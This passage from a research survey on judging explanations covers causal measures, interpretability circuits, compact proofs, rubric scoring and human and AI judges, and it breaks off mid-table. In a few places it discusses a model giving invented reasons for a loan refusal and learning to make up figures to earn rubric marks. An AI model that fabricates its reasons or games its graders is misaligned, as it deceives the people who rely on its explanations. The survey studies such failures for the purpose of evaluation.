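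An appendix to the framework adds a measure of how ad hoc a patch is, adapted from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. A patch H is ad hoc if it explains the awkward data but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any evidence for it. The formula is P(H) − P(H | E, B), where B is the background knowledge, and a higher value is worse. The definition and the formula give different results for the most common kind of patch. If everything else people know is irrelevant to whether a sad Demeter banishes warmth to Australia, the two probabilities are equal and the patch scores zero, even though it fits the definition of ad hoc.

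### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The hv function applies to a whole explanation. For a single cause, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities in 1999 that match the everyday questions "Would it have happened anyway?" and "Would this have been enough?" The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that, when the cause was present and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that, when neither the cause nor the outcome occurred, adding the cause would have produced the outcome.

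Ordinary data cannot reveal either quantity directly, because each case happens only once, with the cause or without it. Two assumptions close the gap. Exogeneity means that the presence of the cause has nothing to do with how a case would respond to it, which an experimenter can arrange by assigning the cause at random. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the outcome in any case. If p₁ is the probability of the outcome with the cause and p₀ the probability without it, then

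PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose a cause raises the probability of an outcome from 0.6 to 0.9. PN is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and PS is 0.3/0.4, or 3/4. Under monotonicity, out of 100 cases, 60 would have the outcome regardless, 30 would have it only with the cause, and 10 would never have it. If all 100 receive the cause, 90 have the outcome, and 30 of those needed the cause. If none receive it, 40 lack the outcome, and 30 of those would have had it with the cause. The cause is therefore usually sufficient but usually unnecessary, and a grader who reports only one figure gives a one-sided account.

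Without monotonicity, the data determine only a range for PN and PS. For example, the cause might produce the outcome in 40 cases and prevent it in 10, while the other 50 have the outcome regardless. The totals would still be 90 and 60, but PN would be 4/9 and PS would be 1.

Pearl's PN and PS also help with the firing squad. Suppose the second rifleman fires on half of occasions, independently of the first. The prisoner always dies when the first man fires and dies half the time when he doesn't, so the first shot has a PN of 1/2 and a PS of 1. On an occasion when both men fire, the first shot is not necessary. PN is an average over a population of cases, so it falls as backup causes become more common, while PS stays at 1 because the first shot is enough to kill by itself.

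The bank's engineer has an advantage over most users of these formulas. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the engineer can run every refused application with and without the cause and count how many refusals disappear, and needs neither assumption to do so. An application can't lack a debt ratio, so removing the cause means replacing the ratio with another value. The engineer has to choose that value, and a ratio of 42% may give a different PN from a ratio of zero.

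### Specificity in bits

Woodward's sense of "specific", in which a tuning dial is a more specific cause than an on-off switch, also has a formula. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015). An experimenter sets the cause to various values and measures how much those settings reveal about the effect. In symbols, the measure is the mutual information

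I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here E is the effect, the hat on C shows that someone sets the cause instead of observing it, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A dial that selects among eight equally likely stations scores 3 bits, since setting it removes all uncertainty about which of the eight will play. A switch that only turns the sound on or off scores at most 1 bit.

Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the measure isn't well defined until someone chooses a probability for each setting of the cause. For example, a model that follows the bank's rule scores 1 bit if half the debt ratios the engineer tries are above 43%, but about 0.34 bits if only one in sixteen is. Graders who want comparable scores must therefore agree on the probabilities first. Giving every setting the same probability measures what the cause could control, whereas using the frequencies in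 real applications measures what it does control.

The measure can also differ sharply from Pearl's. The cause that raised an outcome from 0.6 to 0.9, with a PS of 3/4, carries only about 0.09 bits of information about the outcome if the experimenter applies it half the time. Both numbers are correct, so a single overall score for "specific and necessary" would have to combine quantities that rank the same causes differently.

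### Circuits and the features inside a network

Researchers can remove parts of a neural network much more cleanly than parts of a written paragraph. A network consists of many simple units, called neurons, whose numerical outputs are called activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour, such as filling in the right name at the end of a sentence.

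The usual criteria for circuits come from a 2022 study of a small language model, GPT-2 Small, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi place them within their framework. Let M be the whole network, C the proposed circuit, and F a measure of how well something performs the task. Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). Completeness is stricter, requiring |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit, so that the circuit and the whole network still perform about equally well after the same parts are removed from both. Minimality rules out idle parts by requiring that, for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v after K makes a large difference to performance.

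That last condition is the philosophers' remedy for overdetermination, which is to unload the first rifle before testing the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest such network. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, each of which omits half of the mechanism. Forcing B to 1 while the input is 0 rules out {A}, which predicts 0 when the network outputs 1. Only {A, B} gives the right answer under every such intervention.

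With two units this takes a minute, but a circuit of 20 parts has more than a million subsets to remove. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable in general. Without the minimality requirement, one can add a part that contributes nothing and still have a faithful circuit, which is the same problem as in the hexed salt example. The result also depends on whether a researcher removes a neuron by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with the neuron's activation on some other input. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

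Many researchers describe networks in terms of features instead of neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and then label the features with phrases such as "legal language". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that these explanations are easy to vary. Some features help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on what the network does next, so their values are effectively free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary, or allow more features per sum, whenever the fit is poor. One variant penalizes these additions by scoring the length of the description in bits, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the problem as open.

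*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such a label can mislead. A neuron activates for male doctors in a toy training set where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit that data equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the model may be choosing a masculine word because of a stereotype about the profession. If it detects men, the model may be translating correctly. Only inputs that separate the two traits, such as a female doctor, can show which label is right.

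### Turning an explanation into a proof

The most demanding of these tests turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. A better understanding should produce a shorter proof and a guarantee closer to the network's true accuracy.

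They trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers then examined the models and found that each gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight.

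A proof that used some of this knowledge needed about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. The best of the much shorter proofs, at about 2²¹ operations, relied on the whole explanation and guaranteed 70.2%. Such a proof has to hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation treats a small component as irrelevant, the proof has to allow for whatever values of that component would reduce accuracy the most. Gaps in the explanation therefore lower the guarantee, even if they are harmless. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose weights matched the simplified explanation more closely, which suggests that the guarantee tracks faithfulness.

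This comes closer than hv(E) to the spirit of Deutsch's criterion. A detail that could be almost anything leaves the worst case wide open, and a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs take account of many of the virtues at once. (Jaburi has also worked on developing the method.)

So far the method works only on tiny networks. Gross and colleagues attribute this to what they call compounding structureless noise. One of the matrices in their models is the product of four others. Approximating the product directly caused a small error. When they instead approximated each of the four factors separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors actually mostly cancel, but the researchers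 suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. If so, a good account of a large network might never yield a useful proof. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers many layers of a network at once. The resulting bounds were informative for certain single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but they guaranteed nothing for the full model.

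### Two accounts of one network

Compact proofs have been used to judge only one real dispute, between the two teams with incompatible accounts of the same network. Given two reorderings of five objects, the network had to output the single reordering that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads off the answer. Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network never multiplies matrices. In their account, each neuron checks for one fact about the result, such as whether it moves the first object to fifth place. The neuron receives a number from each of the two reorderings, for instance 2 and −2, and these cancel to zero exactly when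 the fact holds. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings. Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on the network, but still wrote that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 such networks and tried to turn the explanations into proofs of the networks' accuracy. Stander's coset account guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0% for every network. The matrix account didn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and it gave no useful guarantee either. Wu and colleagues then found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors among themselves, which both earlier teams had missed. A proof based on this structure took about a third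 as long as checking every input and guaranteed at least 50.4% accuracy on average.

The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks in that average and zero for most of the rest. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways. Among the 55% of networks without those departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The low scores had thus exposed real gaps in the researchers' understanding.

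Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions were not a risky test in Popper's sense. A poor guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how someone translated the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about the coset account.

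Although the two explanations had been called incompatible, each team had correctly described a property of individual neurons, and the new explanation implies both properties. Neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Researchers had also proposed rival "Clock" and "Pizza" mechanisms for networks that learn clock arithmetic. According to *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, these too are compatible, as two versions of a single mechanism.

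### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a unique true account always exists, as these reconciliations might suggest. They used networks small enough to list every candidate account. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

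They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run by themselves, and found 85. There were about 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR, or some 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that behaved like its steps when they swapped in activations from another input. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

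As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one. Simplicity was not enough to single out one circuit either. The definition of hv(E) would not solve this problem, since a function can have many local maxima.

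So many explanations pass partly because the test is lenient. A circuit that works by itself is sufficient but may be incomplete. In the two-unit network above, an intervention ruled out the partial circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. However, their second search already used interventions and still found 159 matches, so stricter tests would probably shorten the list but not always reduce it to one.

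Recent work suggests that the same problem occurs in large networks, for which toy networks may be a poor guide. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task, because a large network has so many possible combinations of parts that some produce nearly identical outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

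How much this matters depends on whether the alternative explanations conflict. Two circuits may perform the same computation in different parts of the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) checked its own circuits with a functional test and found that they were not interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same results. An engineer who only wants to control a network can likewise accept more than one explanation. But if one passing explanation mentions a postcode and another doesn't, someone who wants to know whether the postcode caused a refusal can't accept both.

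### Asking for claims that someone can check

Some researchers have responded by proposing rules for what counts as an explanation of a network. Lee and colleagues want every interpretability claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say a falsifiable claim about a feature needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and criteria for success or failure. They judge that many current claims fall short because interventions on a feature change several behaviours at once, work on one input but not on a similar one, or have the same effect as interventions on quite different features. They cite a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers had found with chat-style text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Circuits have the same weakness, since replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others of equivalent meaning can yield a substantially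 different one (*Certified Circuits*, 2026).

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a format that a regulator could audit. Each explanation pairs a hypothesis about a part of the model with evidence that the hypothesis is true. A chart showing which inputs mattered most is therefore not an explanation, because it contains no hypothesis about how the model uses them. The hypotheses must cover every part of the model and how the parts combine. Knowing that one part calculates a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure is not enough, since the model might add the two or multiply them. Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a statistical model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. Writing a full set of hypotheses for a model with billions of parameters would be much harder.

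Their rule requires verification, which is weaker than requiring falsifiability. One of their sample hypotheses is that part of a model creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and a few lines of calculus can confirm or refute it. But the hypothesis "this part contributes to the risk estimate" could also be verified, by removing the part and seeing the estimate change, even though it would be equally true of almost any other part of the model.

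## Scoring the text for simplicity, coherence and specificity

Most people who grade a model's explanation have only a few sentences of text and cannot remove part of the model to see what changes. Several research groups have tried to score such text by its wording and logic alone, which requires few resources and no access to the model.

### Two explanations of a balloon

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built a scorer called IBE-Eval based on some of the criteria that Lipton and other philosophers had discussed. They tested it on questions such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. A language model wrote an explanation for each option as a chain of if-then steps. For the first option, it might write that if someone blows into a balloon, it inflates, and if it inflates,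 it expands. IBE-Eval scored the two explanations separately and chose the option whose explanation scored higher.

IBE-Eval's score combines five measures. For consistency, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, translates the steps into the logic programming language Prolog. A solver then tries to derive "the balloon expanded" from "I blew into it", and the explanation gets 1 if the solver finds a proof and 0 otherwise. Two measures approximate simplicity. Proof depth is the number of if-then rules in the proof, which is two for the balloon. Concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the question nor the answer, so steps that brought in air and rubber would have a drift of 2. For coherence, a small language model rates how strongly each "if" supports its "then", and IBE-Eval averages the ratings. Another small model measures how much the explanation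 hedges, using words such as "might" and "probably". Dalal and colleagues fitted the weight of each measure on questions with known answers.

The researchers used 500 questions from COPA, a hand-written set about everyday causes and effects, and 500 from E-CARE, a larger crowd-sourced set. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 wrote the explanations. The ranges below cover all three models. Guessing would score 50%.

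| How the better explanation was chosen | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51–55% | 54% |
| Hedging alone | 61–70% | 56–60% |
| All five measures | 70–77% | 70–74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 47–63% | 43–61% |
| People | 91–100% | 90–92% |

Consistency was almost useless because the models wrote valid arguments for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. Popper had the same complaint about Adler's psychology, which he said could explain any behavior. The other measures worked better because wrong answers were harder to defend. Proofs for wrong answers were about 6% longer, introduced about 10% more new concepts, and hedged more.

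IBE-Eval's scores also correlated more strongly with human preferences than the judge's did (0.64 against 0.31). But the judge, GPT-3.5, sometimes did worse than chance, so outperforming it is little evidence that IBE-Eval would outperform today's judges. The human readers were the paper's own authors, and anyone who knows about balloons can pick the right option without weighing the explanations.

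The 77% measures how often the better-scoring explanation belonged to the right answer. It doesn't measure faithfulness. Each model argued for both options on request, so at least one explanation in each pair could not have been its reason for answering. IBE-Eval doesn't check facts either, and Dalal and colleagues found that false but logically valid explanations could pass.

They list "hardness to variation" among the philosophers' criteria but don't measure it, saying that doing so would probably need progress in both philosophy and language technology. The measures they did use are poor substitutes, because replacing Demeter with Artemis throughout the myth of the seasons wouldn't change its proof depth, concept drift or hedging.

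### Explanations that add nothing

An explanation can look simple because it only repeats the question. "The balloon expanded because I blew into it" has a concept drift of zero. Dalal and colleagues found that only about 2% of explanations introduced no new concept, perhaps because the prompt required several steps.

*REV* (2022) calls such a sentence a vacuous rationale and scores an explanation by how much it adds to one. If Y is the answer, B the vacuous sentence and R the explanation, the added information is

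H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

where H is how uncertain a trained model remains about the answer after reading the text. *RORA* (2024) identifies a flaw in this. The vacuous sentence already contains the answer, so the first term is close to zero and even an excellent explanation has almost no uncertainty left to remove. Dropping B from the formula doesn't help, because then an explanation can score highly just by restating the answer. *RORA* therefore separates the words that give the answer away from the rest of the explanation, and tries to give credit only for the rest.

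Other explanations add information, but it would fit hundreds of other cases. For example, "The accused committed theft because he dishonestly took another person's property" would fit every theft case. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), human graders scored 300 explanations of why a law did or didn't apply to a case. The top score of 2 required some specific details of the case. An explanation that only paraphrased the law could get a 1, and this was a common fault in the bad explanations.

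One could test for this without a grader by attaching the explanation to a different question. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers swapped explanations between the worked examples in a prompt. Models usually did worse on new questions after the swap, but sometimes only slightly, and in one case they did slightly better. An explanation that fits another question as well as its own is generic. However, these results are only indirect evidence that the explanations were generic, because a misplaced explanation may still help a model by showing it what sort of reasoning the task needs.

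### Asking a reader to mark the text

With a rubric, a human or AI reader scores a text by answering set questions about it. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric made entirely of yes-or-no questions. An explanation must first contain a choice and a reason for it, and then be grammatical, coherent, concise and so on. If it also offers evidence, that evidence must be plausible. Two experts and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubric to 920 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions and judged few of them bad. When an AI model's explanation failed, it was nearly always for not being concise, often because it repeated details from the question, whereas people's explanations more often failed on coherence.

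Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left fidelity, which is close to faithfulness, out of their rubric because it concerns the inner workings of AI models and they wanted the rubric to work for any kind of explanation. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning.

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, come closer to scoring specificity and necessity. After seeing a few labelled examples, four models classified photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects, and explained each choice. They wrote the explanations in four formats, ranging from ordinary prose to formal logic. A version of GPT-5 then looked at each photograph and scored its explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

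Specificity depends on the share of the features mentioned that are precise, concrete and non-generic. An explanation scores 5 if all of them are, 3 if between 34% and 66% are, and 1 if none are. Conciseness depends on how much a reader could delete without losing meaning. An explanation scores 5 if nothing can be deleted, 4 if one sentence can, and 1 if most of the content can.

Conciseness scores barely differed, averaging between 4.81 and 4.97 in all four formats. Specificity varied more. Explanations that listed features with their values and built rules from them had the highest average, 4.14, while the formal-logic explanations averaged only 2.85 despite scoring 4.94 for conciseness.

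Three researchers marked a sample of 192 explanations by hand, with two of them marking each explanation. The judge's marks correlated with theirs at 0.61 for specificity, 0.50 for conciseness, and only 0.38 for whether the photograph showed everything the explanation mentioned. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the two lower figures to most explanations scoring close to 5, which left few differences to rank. That is reasonable, but it also means that nobody yet knows how well the judge would do on a batch with many explanations that are padded or contain invented details.

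An explanation can also be "specific" in their sense without ruling out alternatives. For example, "four white paws" is a concrete feature, but plenty of breeds have them. A separate criterion, local discriminativeness, measures whether the features mentioned distinguish the chosen class from the other options, which is closer to what Popper wanted. It also correlated more strongly with classification accuracy, at 0.30 to 0.35 in the three less formal formats, compared with about 0.13 to 0.18 for specificity across all four. A grader who can use only one of the two should probably choose discriminativeness.

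Defining specificity more strictly doesn't guarantee a stable score. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven developers the same 1,946 transcripts of company managers answering analysts' questions. One prompt told the models to count seven kinds of specific item, including names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. This left much less to judgement than rating sentiment, but the models' rankings of the transcripts correlated at 0.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for sentiment.

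They disagreed about both the number of specific items and the total number of words. The typical count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. These were cheap models from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less but still substantially. Anyone who builds a specificity score should use ordinary software to do the counting, and should not treat marks from different judges as if they were on the same scale.

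### Three explanations of one refusal

The bank's model from earlier refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. Here are three explanations it could have written, with the marks their text would get under the rubric of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues.

| Explanation | Specificity | Conciseness | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The applicant's overall risk profile gave cause for concern." | 1 | 5 | Too vague to test |
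| "The applicant's postcode is 9417, and the model would have approved the same application from 9452." | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| "Debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income, above the bank's limit of 43%." | 5 | 5 | No, invented |

The rubric usefully flags the first explanation, but it can't distinguish between the other two, because both give precise, checkable details with no unnecessary words.

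A fact-checker with the bank's files wouldn't help much, because the debt figure and the limit in the third explanation are both correct. Only its account of what the model did is invented. If the model had written 52% instead of 45%, the fact-checker would catch the error, but the marks for specificity and conciseness would both still be 5. The details can vary freely without affecting the score, which is what Deutsch disliked about the Persephone myth. A model rewarded for such marks could learn to make up figures.

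A better rubric can't fix this. Suppose a second bank's model actually applies the 43% rule and produces the third explanation word for word. The explanation is faithful in that case, but the two texts are identical. Any score computed from the text alone must therefore be the same for both, and wrong for one of them.

Text can still provide clues. IBE-Eval beat chance partly because the models hedged more when defending wrong answers, and a model might also hedge more when it invents its reasons. But this clue depends on the model's writing habits and fails when the model invents reasons confidently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that we should expect this, because training models to write text that people find compelling optimises for what Lipton called loveliness at the expense of likeliness.

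Some text measures would probably score the invented explanation higher than the true one. IBE-Eval's coherence measure rates how strongly each reason supports its conclusion, and a debt above the limit supports a refusal far better than a postcode does. The true explanation would score lower because the model's actual reason was bad.

### Needed by the text or needed by the model

The conciseness scale's question about deletion tests only whether the text needs the words, not whether the model's decision depended on the factors they describe. The third explanation needs its debt figure, for example, although the engineer found that reducing the debt didn't change the model's decision.

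The same mismatch occurs in chains of thought, where the model writes the text before it answers. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributed by making the model finish the problem many times from just before the step and again from just after it. The step's "advantage" is the difference that it makes to the chance of reaching the original answer:

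advantage = P(same answer, starting after the step) − P(same answer, starting before it)

In one geometry problem, a step in the model's reasoning raised a possible error in the problem setup and had no measurable effect. A later step raised the possibility that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led the model to a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The second step is more specific, so a specificity rubric would have picked the right one, although Du and colleagues present the two as indistinguishable to a reader.

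That was one pair, however, and AI judges did badly when Du and colleagues asked them to find the important steps in general. Only about 2% of the steps that a small model wrote without its "thinking" mode had a substantial effect on the answer. The best judge did better than chance, but its score was only a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained specifically for the task reached about half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right.

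A step can also be essential to the logic and have no advantage. For example, evaluating a long expression of ANDs and ORs requires working out the part inside the brackets, and a written solution without that step is incomplete. But a capable model will get the right answer from any point in the solution, so the step doesn't change its chances. The step may still have contributed, because a model restarted just before it can write the same calculation again.

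It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and penalize steps that matter. A reader marking for conciseness would cross out remarks such as "let me check that again" because they contain nothing about the problem. But in the same small model's correct solutions, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the kinds of step most often found to matter, although there were few of them. Removing them all would get the solution a better mark but hide some of what got the model to its answer.

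Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried deleting steps instead. They took maths problems that five models could rarely solve without writing out their reasoning, and looked for a short selection of steps that still led each model to the right answer and that the model was still fairly likely to write. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, ranked the steps by importance, and the researchers tried deleting the least important first. For one model on one problem set, this left 41% of the steps, while trying deletions in random order left 30%. Random order also left fewer steps in the other nine combinations of model and problem set.

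In a second test, Gemini sorted individual steps into important and removable ones. It was right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations at each step, rather than the words, was right at least 80% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Nikankin and colleagues had trained it for the task and had used signals from inside the same models to decide which steps counted as important. But this advantage can't explain why Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in the first test, which used neither the classifier nor those labels.

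## What human readers and AI judges reward

An explanation's wording doesn't show whether its details are true, so graders often ask a person or another model to check them against evidence. Experiments suggest that both often give credit for a detail without checking it.

### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The undergraduates then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

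Even when the researchers reworded the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist, 57% of a new group rated the combination higher. Training in statistics helped, since only 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the mistake on a similar version. Medical expertise did not prevent the error in problems about patients. Practising doctors compared a rare symptom with the same symptom plus a typical one, and on average 91% ranked the pair as more likely.

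The pattern also appeared when one group ranked a list containing the combined statement and another ranked a list containing its parts. Nobody compared the two directly, so it's less likely that people were just reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Other psychologists have blamed the word "probable", which has several everyday meanings, and the error becomes much rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities. The wording may explain part of the result, but Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version that never used the word. Students could win $25 if a sequence they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does too, but 65% of the students who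 played for real money bet on the longer one. The extra green made it look more like what such a die would produce.

Some of their other problems are closer to explanations. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction, who was under police investigation. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee as more likely than that he was a drug addict. For another group, the statement added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police, and the figure rose to 50%. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error at a congress in 1982. One group's average estimate of the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year was 0.14%. Another group's estimate for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations was 0.47%.

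Popper pointed out that adding detail to a claim makes it less likely to be true. In these experiments, added detail made people more confident, but only when it fit the story. When the researchers left out the description of Linda and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone put the two statements in the right order.

### Brain scans that explain nothing

The motive in the murder story would have been relevant if true, but in 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested details that had no bearing on the explanation. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point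 of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added, irrelevant sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe.

Weisberg and colleagues gave good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant neuroscience, to 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found the good explanations less satisfying when they included it. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people choosing between a good and a bad explanation in a related experiment usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

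Later results were mixed. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reported that most attempts to replicate this finding and a similar one about brain images had failed. In the paper's own experiments, people found a neuroscience study sound when its result suited their beliefs and criticised the identical study when it didn't. A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, summarised by Väth and colleagues, pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a small but statistically clear effect among laypeople.

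Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 by itself and 0.28 with the brain sentence. The bad one averaged about zero with or without it. In the second, 430 people rated explanations of 18 phenomena online, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The online study is better evidence because the classroom result rests on one item. Its results fit the original pattern, although the gap between good and bad explanations was surprisingly small.

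The explanation works equally well without the sentence about brain scans, just as the hexed salt would have dissolved without the hex. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label, such as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive power". These findings suggest that lay readers can mistake detail for support. The 2008 study also suggests that graders should know the subject, because the experts in it gave explanations lower ratings for irrelevant detail.

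### The same answer with and without an explanation

AI judges are trained on far more text than any expert has read, but they don't necessarily check the claims they are given. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that process both images and text, using a benchmark called JUPE. Each item has an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, which the judge rates as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The images include medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The judge sees no reference answer, so it has to rely on the image.

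The researchers varied only the explanation, keeping the image, question and answer the same. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. It also wrote three kinds of explanation, mostly 80 to 100 words long: the chain of thought it produced with the answer, a plain justification written afterwards, and a deliberately persuasive argument. The persuasive argument came in versions using 41 techniques, ranging from expert endorsement to threats.

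One control, the vacuous text, referred to "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" without mentioning anything in the image. The other, the mismatched text, was a chain of thought about a different question from the same field. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, counting both "probably incorrect" and "definitely incorrect" as rejections.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
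|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
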